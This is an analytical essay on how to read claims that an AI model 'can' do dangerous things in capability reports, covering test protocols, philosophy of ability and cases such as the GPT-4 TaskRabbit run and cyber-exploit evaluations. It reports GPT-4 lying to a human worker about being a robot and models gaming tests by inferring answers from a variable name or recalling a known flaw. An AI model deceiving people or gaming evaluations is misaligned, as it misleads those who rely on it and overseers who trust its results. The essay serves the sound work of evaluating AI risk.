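# What "can" means in dangerous capability reports: possibility, frequency and probability claims

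## Dangerous capability reports and three claims they make

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, an AI model performs tasks that could contribute to serious harm. Most concern attacks on computer networks, chemical and biological weapons, or the automation of AI research. Some are virology exams that software marks in minutes. In others, the model works for hours inside a simulated company network. Still others compare volunteers who attempt laboratory work with the model's help to a second group that has only the internet.

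Developers and government institutes publish the results in model reports, which are also called system cards, model cards or risk reports. The meaning of many claims in these reports depends on the word "can". A sentence such as "the model can break into a corporate network" may mean that the model did so once, that it does so at some rate under stated conditions, or that somebody's network is in real danger. Good evidence for one of these readings may be poor evidence for another.

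### Who runs the tests and what the results decide

Developers test their own models, usually before release and sometimes during training or afterwards. Governments also test them, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), along with seven other countries and the European Union. Developers also bring in outside groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, though their work there covered alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than raw capability.

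Developers tend to start with tests that take few resources and move on to those that take more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes the usual order. First, the developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a long stretch of the attack.

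A good model report would let an outsider reconstruct what was tested and how the results were judged. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. They want developers to state which threat the test is relevant to, which model version was tested and with which safeguards active, how many runs there were, how people score on the same questions, and what result would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability. They found that many model reports leave out even basic details of method.

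The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain such thresholds. The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which either determines whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study. Company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI may not release a model at the level it calls High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The level above High is Critical, which OpenAI first assigned to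 a model in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the April 2025 framework by August 2026.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI sets the High threshold at a model that "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools they had in 2021. The next column of the same table lists the associated risk as "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror events". The first entry describes an ability and the second a likelihood, but a capability test gives direct evidence only of the ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates the two more. Google first assesses inherent risk, meaning what the model might contribute to if nobody restrained it, and then residual risk, meaning what remains once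 safeguards are in place.

### Inside a test

An invented example illustrates the terms. An institute tests a model, M, on the hazardous task of taking control of a server in a simulated company network and reading a file stored there. M reads the file in 3 of 100 runs.

Each of the 100 runs is a trial, one complete attempt from a fresh start. Repetition matters because a language model may behave differently when given the same prompt twice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) says that some variation persists even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

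The protocol is the full set of test conditions. In the example, M has a command line, ordinary hacking tools and a spending limit for each trial, and the network has known weaknesses and no human defenders. The protocol also fixes the model version and the prompts. Changing any of these conditions might turn the 3 into 0 or 40. The institute has no standard protocol to adopt. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

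The protocol includes a scoring rule, which defines success. Here, M must read the file. The count would have been higher if the institute had given credit for just reaching the server. A model may also satisfy the rule without doing the task, for example by finding a solution file that an engineer accidentally left in the test environment. NAAIMES lists this among the common faults of evaluations and advises evaluators to read transcripts, because a total score will not reveal it.

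Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes several techniques, including prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of the model criticize one another. These techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that testers did too little to elicit its abilities, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, which is why NAAIMES recommends a separate set of questions for each.

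Test results also depend on the model's safeguards, which are refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. With safeguards off, a test measures what M could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model. With safeguards on, it measures what M does for a user who is subject to them. OpenAI aims to measure the first in its capability tests and uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Neither setting works for both purposes. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating dangerous capabilities, explains why. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so a knowledge score alone overstates the risk. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers, so a refusal rate alone understates the risk. In the example, the institute switched the safeguards off.

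### The three claims

With that vocabulary in place, the possible meanings of "M can do it" come apart.

- **Possibility claim:** there is some protocol P under which at least one trial succeeds.
- **Frequency claim:** k of n trials succeed under protocol P.
- **Probability claim:** Pr(H in T | D) = x. That is, the chance of harm H within period T, given deployment D, is x.

The possibility claim is true of M, because it requires only one success and M had three. The claim is modest, because "some protocol" includes any protocol, however generous. It would be true even if the institute gave M an easy target and a huge budget.

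For the frequency claim, k is 3, n is 100 and P is everything in the institute's setup. Of the protocols anyone has tried, "M takes over the server 3% of the time" is true only of this one. Even there, 3% is an estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how far the underlying rate may be above or below it. A rate reported without its protocol is hard to interpret, like a car's fuel consumption reported without saying whether the car was driving uphill.

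The probability claim is about what happens when a model is deployed. H might be "someone uses M to shut down a hospital's computers", and T the coming year. D must specify who can get the model, with which tools and which safeguards, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of civilizational risk, points out, a model assessed under restricted access may pose different risks with more powerful tools or different users. The institute's 100 trials included no deployment, hospital or criminal, so it does not follow from them that someone will use M to cause harm this year.

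### What follows from what

If k is at least 1, the possibility claim is true, provided the successes were not artifacts of a faulty scoring rule. But we can't infer the frequency from the possibility claim, because a reader told only that M has succeeded cannot tell whether it took one trial or ten thousand. And 0 successes in 100 trials would not have shown that M is incapable of the task, since M might succeed rarely, or might succeed with a better prompt.

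Applying the 3% to another protocol requires assuming that the two protocols are alike in whatever drives success. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but it isn't when one protocol uses an undefended simulated network and the other involves a bank with a security team on night shift.

Getting from a rate to a probability of harm takes more premises still, and a little arithmetic shows how much work they do. Suppose N people each make one serious attempt during the year, and each attempt independently has a chance r of ending in harm. Then

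Pr(H) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With the test result, r = 0.03, and N = 100, the formula gives about 95%. (The same arithmetic gives pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k trials.) But the 3% came from trials with no safeguards and no defenders. If one attempt in fifty gets past the safeguards, and real servers are captured a tenth as often as the simulated one, r becomes 0.03 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.00006, and the chance of harm is about 0.6%. If nobody tries, it is zero. The test result is the same in each case, and every other number is an assumption about the world outside the laboratory. Even the 0.6% assumes that a captured server always leads to harm.

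A claim that a model raises the probability of harm does not always depend on a claim that the model can cause the harm by itself. Suppose M had failed all 100 trials, each time at the last step, and that any competent criminal can do the last step unaided. M could then raise the chance of harm considerably without ever having taken over a server by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues more generally that what matters is how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harm, and that actors start with very different skills, money and equipment. The same assistance may help a novice who lacks a laboratory very little and a team that has one a great deal.

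### What the mistakes cost

Mistaking a possibility claim for a probability claim causes a false alarm. Readers might treat three successes against an undefended network as a forecast of attacks, and a developer or regulator might then restrict a model that defenders could have used. This is a real loss in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws.

A summary can also be falsely reassuring, as when the institute gets a low rate with a poor prompt or with safeguards on, and somebody reports it as "M cannot do this". McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers who publish only results from safeguarded models, which look less dangerous than they would once users found a way round the safeguards. The error is hardest to undo when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because no one can recall them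 afterwards.

The same ambiguity makes capability thresholds hard to apply. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a threshold for AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This wording leaves open how much help is significant and how many of those people it must reach. Without a protocol and a rate, two honest testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "measurable" risk tiers, but these are hard to define. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

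Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3 of the policy that February, wrote that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but because of its uncertainty it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

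## Conceptual analysis: what it takes to be able to do something

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model has "the ability" to help someone make them, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an ability. Their examples mostly involve darts and golf, but the same disagreements arise over AI models. On one account, a single success is enough, while on another, a person can succeed half the time and still lack the ability.

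### One possible success

The weakest account comes from linguistics. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, defined "can" as compatibility with a background of facts, which varies with the context. Applied to abilities, the idea is:

"S can A" is true if and only if S does A in at least one accessible situation.

A situation is accessible if it keeps the relevant facts about S and S's surroundings as they are. A penguin can't fly, because it stays on the ground in every situation where it has a penguin's body. Whether a "can" claim is true can depend heavily on which facts we hold fixed. "M can reach the server" may be false if we hold the firewall fixed and true if we don't. The possibility claim has the same structure, with protocols in place of situations.

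Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, objected that the possibility account makes it too easy to count as having an ability. A poor darts player who once hits the bull's-eye may still lack the ability to hit it. The lucky throw proves that a bull's-eye was compatible with the player's arm, eyesight and distance from the board, which is all the account requires.

Even someone who succeeds often may lack the ability. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) quotes another of Kenny's examples, in which Kenny never knows whether "seize" follows the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses. He spells the word correctly half the time, but he still can't spell it. Kenny also objected on logical grounds to the view that "can" means "does in some accessible situation". On that view, anyone who can draw a red card or a black card must either be able to draw a red one or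 be able to draw a black one. But someone facing a shuffled, face-down deck can certainly draw one or the other, and doesn't seem able to draw either color at will.

Mandelkern thinks Kenny is wrong about flukes. If a small child throws a dart wildly, aiming for the bull's-eye, and hits it, Mandelkern holds that she was able to hit it on that throw, although beforehand it was very unlikely that she was able to. Mandelkern argues that how people judge the probability of such claims fits a conditional account of ability rather than one that requires control. Even if Mandelkern is right, the lucky throw shows only what she was able to do on that occasion.

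### Success if one tries

An obvious repair is to require that success be reasonably likely. But a professor in the middle of a lecture is able to take off her shoes and walk out, and there is almost no chance that she will. What seems to matter is what would happen if she tried. This is the conditional account, which goes back to David Hume:

"S can A" is true if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

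This analysis gives the right answer about the professor, and it explains our doubts about the child with the dart, since few people would say that she'd hit the bull's-eye if she tried. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes counterexamples in both directions. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, who would succeed in taking a piece if he tried but can't bring himself to try. He meets the condition but seems to lack the ability. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses doesn't meet the condition, yet she is surely able to sink putts like that.

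One response to the golfer case distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has only the general ability to serve. At the service line with a racquet, the player also has the specific ability. Perhaps the golfer had the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability to sink that one.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) changed the condition in *Agentive Modals*. On their account, S can A if there is some practically available action such that, if S tried to do it, S would A. The action need not be A, so the golfer could have made the shot by, for example, aiming a little to the right. But taking the candy was never practically available to the man with the phobia.

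Whether an action is available depends partly on what the person knows. Suppose a plane is falling, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. A passenger can press any of the buttons, but she doesn't know which is the right one. If the crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she shouldn't say yes. Mandelkern and colleagues call this the subjective reading of "can". There is also an objective reading, on which someone who knew the right button could say that she can turn on the autopilot by pressing button seven.

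For general abilities, they require only that S can do the thing in a suitable proportion of normal situations. The proportion may be low for hard tasks. We say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make difficult three-point shots even if he misses most of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article points out that the account does not explain "practically available" independently of ability, so we still don't know why the candy is available to some people and not others. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) argues that the candy objection defeats the new version too.

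### From people to models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional account to AI. They begin with a naive test, in which an evaluator asks the model one question under one set of conditions and decides from the result whether the model has the ability. They then fix the test's faults one at a time.

The first fault is that the model may have been lucky. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything, including a working computer virus, but it would be silly to say it can write viruses. So an ability requires reliable success over a range of questions.

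Conversely, a capable model may fail because of the conditions, just as an expert on Chinese vases might miss a forgery in bad light. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained core and treat everything around it as background conditions, including the prompt, the sampling method, the tools and the content filters. Failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. With both corrections, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning already assume this.

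It still isn't enough, because a model can reliably give right answers by coincidence. Tell a model to output 57 whatever you ask, then ask for 23 + 34. It answers correctly without adding anything. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers does much the same on a larger scale. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional:

A model M is able to do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across test questions that M succeeds at A when its output is best explained by its being directed at A.

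They say a model is "trying" to do A when it is directed at A, without supposing that the model has a will. Under the behavioral test they propose, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. The model told to output 57 fails this test, because it would still output 57 if the question were 24 + 34.

The same idea applies to the invented institute's server test. Suppose the institute changes the contents of the target file and runs the trial again. M will return the new contents if it breaks in, but the old contents if it copies a leftover solution.

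To evaluate a model, evaluators run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the rest reliably succeed under at least one of those sets of conditions. Harding and Sharadin admit that this behavioral test has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the task. Behavior may also fit several explanations equally well, in which case evaluators may have to look inside the model.

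### A rare success, a refusal and an expert prompt

Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 trials. On the possibility account, it can do the task. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one success does little to show whether it can. If the other 999 trials were genuine attempts, the model is unreliable under those conditions, though it might be reliable under others. If 990 of the trials were refusals, the model succeeded in one of ten attempts, a much better rate but one based on very little evidence.

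Machine-learning researchers have made similar distinctions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, treats a task as effectively impossible for a model if its probability of success is below a tiny threshold, and treats the model as reliably capable if that probability is above a second, higher threshold. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials would probably fall in the unstable region between the two. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar questions. It warns against concluding much from a single failure, which might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring software.

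A model's refusals aren't attempts, so they don't count against its ability. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries, and that how often it succeeds when it tries stays about the same. A little further training or the right prompts easily undo the effect. A content filter is more like the bubble wrap in an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, where someone has the general ability to break a vase but can't break it now because it is wrapped. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability, but the deployed system would lack the specific ability.

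The case is hardest when the model would never try, whatever anyone did to it. Harding and Sharadin concede that we would then want to say the training had removed the ability, even though their conditional might still be true. Lehrer's candy example raises the same problem. They suggest borrowing the notion of practically available actions if the account needs it, but that notion is itself disputed. A model that always refuses also leaves the evaluator with no attempts to score. The evaluator can instead test a version retrained to comply, but Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a different model, and its successes as indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is better when less retraining was needed.

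A model that succeeds only when an expert writes the prompt still has the ability, because the definition requires only that there be some set of background conditions under which it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin recommend giving each model the prompts that suit it best when comparing models, as long as the prompt doesn't hand over the answer. Whether novices can do it with the model is a separate question, which they leave to other work. The novice is in the position of the passenger on the plane, because a working prompt exists and is easy to type, but the novice doesn't know what it is. That obstacle mostly disappears once somebody posts the prompt online.

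### Capability and propensity

All these accounts concern what a model would achieve if someone told it to do a task. Its propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. The professor who could walk out of her lecture but won't has the capability without the propensity. The institute told M to break into the server, so the 3 successes in 100 don't show whether M would break into one while tidying a spreadsheet.

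The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test scores, in which the chance of success rises with ability θ and falls with difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here a sets how sharply the chance rises. More ability always helps. With a propensity, a model can have too much or too little, so they multiply two such curves:

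P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only between the limits l and u. If a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, the second option is worth the most on average, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the propensities of six families of models, and found that measurements from one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted behavior better than either did alone. The propensities were mild, such as preferring red to blue, so we don't yet know whether the method works for something like unprompted hacking.

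Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to report a further propensity, how often a model tries when someone asks. If success requires trying, then

Pr(success) = Pr(try) × Pr(success | try)

Suppose one model refuses 99 of every 100 requests and succeeds at 40% of the rest, while another attempts all of them and succeeds 0.4% of the time. Both have an overall success rate of 0.4%. A trick that stopped all refusals would raise the first model's rate to 40% and leave the second model's unchanged.

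### Hidden quantifiers

Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from what the sentence leaves out. "M can help people take over servers" might be about some servers or most, an exceptional user or a typical one, one attempt or every attempt. The "can" in OpenAI's High threshold for biology is ambiguous in similar ways.

Imagine that ten users each make ten attempts on each of ten servers with M's help, and that 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. All 100 successes might be on one badly configured server, which every user captures every time. They might all belong to one expert, who captures every server every time and might have managed without M. Or each user might capture each server once in ten attempts. In all three cases, the success rate is 10% and the sentence is true. But in the first case, fixing one server would prevent every success, while in the third, any of the users can capture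 any of the servers by trying repeatedly.

Kikkert's *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* separates two of these dimensions. Local control distinguishes an ability from lucky success, and global availability means being able to act in a variety of circumstances. Everyone attacking the badly configured server has complete local control but very little global availability.

The order of the quantifiers matters too. "One prompt works on most servers" is a much stronger claim than "for most servers, some prompt works". An attacker could reuse the single prompt on a new server, but if each server needs its own prompt, somebody has to find it first. Harding and Sharadin's definition uses the stronger order, because it requires one set of background conditions that works reliably across questions.

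### Which reading a security reader should prefer

There is a good case for the weak reading in security, because an attacker can often retry, discard the failures and pick the easiest target. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Harding and Sharadin, who otherwise insist on reliability, accept that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

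The objection to the weak reading is that nearly everything satisfies it. Even UNIFORM does, so a reader who took every possibility claim as a warning couldn't tell a dangerous model from a random one. One success also isn't enough if the attacker can't recognize it or can't tolerate the failures. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, but a novice with 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, may never find out which. Failed attempts on a guarded network may alert its defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure can use up weeks and scarce materials.

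The reliability reading is better, provided the bar depends on how many attempts the attacker can afford. With N independent attempts, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success when the success rate is

r = 1 − 0.5^(1/N)

For 1,000 attempts, r is about 0.07%, and for three attempts it is about 21%. So a model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials is reliable enough for someone who can make 1,000 attempts against a copy of the target, but nearly useless to someone who will be locked out after the third. UNIFORM fails in both cases because, with 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing any particular 100-token script is about 1 in 10^470. Even odds are only a convenient standard, and a reader might reasonably choose much lower odds for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

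## Demonstrations: what one success shows

Much of the published evidence about dangerous capabilities consists of demonstrations with no success rate. A demonstration is a documented success offered as evidence that something is possible. One valid success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, however often the model failed before. If the institute had concluded after 99 failures that M could not take over the server, a success on the hundredth trial would have proved it wrong.

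One success leaves most other questions open. If M succeeded in the only trial anyone ran, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Success on one server is also weak evidence that M would succeed on others, and no evidence that anybody will attack them.

All this assumes the success was valid, which can be hard to tell from a summary. The field's best-known demonstration involved much more human help than people usually mention when they describe it.

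### The TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, briefly described the model messaging a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment.

The testers, ARC Evals (now METR), later published a log of the run, *The TaskRabbit example*. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page to it in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when the model's commands were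 ambiguous.

The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in, and it proposed delegating the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle. The website presented a second one, and this was when the worker asked about robots and the model lied. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it expired before the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run before the model got into the account.

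The lie itself is a valid demonstration. Nobody told GPT-4 to deceive the worker, and just before replying it had reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. But the log doesn't show that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone, or that it could have used the website without a researcher's help.

ARC Evals had a sensible reason for helping, since the testers wanted to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models". The system card also reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in preliminary tests, in a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database. The story about the worker spread much more widely than that finding. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* opened by saying that the model "contracted a Taskrabbit to bypass a CAPTCHA test". *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay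 about such tales, quotes a later version in which the model "was able to hire a human through TaskRabbit" and then lied about it. That version left out the prompt, the researcher and the expired puzzle.

### What to check

The TaskRabbit story could be corrected because the testers published their log. A log is the first thing to look for, since it lets an outsider reconstruct what the model did and what everyone else did. When the result is software, a tester can also run it again. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws into working exploits, runs each exploit over several rounds and rearranges the target's memory between them, so an exploit that depends on one lucky arrangement will fail. Rerunning an exploit confirms that it works, but the tester needs new trials of the model to find out whether it would write the exploit again.

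A success may also come from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the answer. Security testers can largely avoid this by looking for zero-days, which are flaws the software's developers don't yet know about.

Shortcuts and scoring errors are harder to spot from a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the model how many were right, but some early versions worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true".

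A person may help the model at any stage of a demonstration, by picking the target, giving a hint halfway through, or improving the result afterwards. This help is legitimate, and real attackers will help their models too. But the demonstration then shows what the model and that particular person can do together, rather than what the model can do alone.

Even when the model clearly did the work, a reader needs to know what defenses it faced. Software in a laboratory may lack protections that the public release has, and usually nobody is watching for intruders. The number of attempts also matters, because a press release can describe a success on the first try and one on the thousandth in the same way. If a free scanner finds the same flaw in a minute, the model's success is real but adds little to what attackers could already do.

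### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

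- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

Hardened systems have extra protections that make their flaws difficult to exploit.

The simplest evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and it earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running its own code on the target. OpenAI counted the best results from five attempts, and a single attempt that ran code earned full credit. A perfect score therefore means that at least one of Astra's five attempts at each flaw succeeded. This measure,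 called pass@5, can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt succeeded independently 60% of the time, a model would still have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. The target was also only the engine, not a full production browser.

OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and got in that way. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the success isn't evidence that Astra can build an exploit from an unfamiliar flaw, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

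So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Astra is unlikely to have memorized those two, since V8's maintainers didn't know about them.

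The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on complete products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas. Astra built a working exploit chain against a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The finished chain escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Against a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

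Set beside the wording of the first condition, the evidence looks like this:

| Words in the condition | Best evidence | Does it meet the words directly? |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Both chains worked and used previously unknown flaws | Yes |
| "hardened" | The browser's public release and a hardened operating system | Yes, for these two |
| "without human intervention" | An opening prompt for each, and one further request for the browser | Very nearly |
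| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used products, attacked in a laboratory | Yes for the software, no for the organizations that run it |
| "many" | One browser and one operating system | No, this needs generalization |
| "all severity levels" | Severe flaws, mostly | No, this needs generalization |

Generalizing from two systems to many is reasonable if the two are at least as hard to break as the rest. They are probably harder than most, because attackers and defenders both study browsers and operating systems closely. The two are also quite different from each other. But OpenAI chose the targets and hasn't named them, and its account of the two chains omits the number of runs and whether Astra failed against anything else. Irregular, an outside tester, reported zero-days in several other kinds of product but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

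The phrase "all severity levels" is odd, because severity measures how much damage a flaw allows, not how hard it is to exploit. A minor flaw may be harder to exploit than a serious one because it gives an attacker so little to work with. So success with severe flaws doesn't establish success at every level. But severe flaws do most of the damage, so this gap matters less than the gap between two and many.

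The evidence for the second condition is thinner. The browser chain began with a goal and ended with control of something valuable, but an attack on a company also involves getting somebody to open the file, avoiding detection, and moving from one computer to the next. The operating-system chain assumed that the attacker already had an account on the machine.

OpenAI's summary follows the first condition. It wrote that with "the right tools and access", Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary keeps "many", the word with the least direct support, and omits the severity levels. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported the perfect ExploitBench score without OpenAI's warning about contamination.

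OpenAI had a good case for acting anyway. Its tests gave only a lower bound on Astra's abilities. The harms it wanted to prevent include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A model with these skills might also take unauthorized actions before release, while OpenAI was still developing it. Meeting the word "many" literally would have required breaking into product after product before adopting the stronger safeguards. Acting early meant delaying parts of Astra's development, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, but delays and interruptions are much easier to reverse than a major attack.

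This argument is about which mistake would be worse, and it can succeed even if the evidence doesn't fully meet the threshold as written. It doesn't make the determination a forecast. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model was Critical, because the company judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

### Mythos Preview's zero-days

Anthropic had made an even broader claim in April, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a program to help defenders use the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in "every major operating system and every major web browser". With so many findings, a reader needs to know how many are real, how serious they are and who checked them, rather than whether the model can find a zero-day at all.

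Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described a few of the findings in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. They found it in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run to pay for. (The other runs weren't all wasted, since the series produced several dozen more findings.)

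They also specified how much humans had helped. By "fully autonomously", they meant that no human took part after the initial request. Mythos Preview met that definition when it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that gave an outsider complete control of a server. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited the same flaw, but only with human guidance. For some of the browser exploits, researchers worked with Mythos Preview to make its initial result more serious, so the final versions were joint work.

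Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. The model found ways to corrupt the Linux kernel's memory remotely, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. It succeeded only with attacks that start from an account on the machine. A reader who saw only the successes might have assumed that the model could carry out remote attacks as well.

In April, outsiders could check very little of this. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, which are short strings computed from the hidden documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that the flaw is real. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company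 was in effect asking people to trust it.

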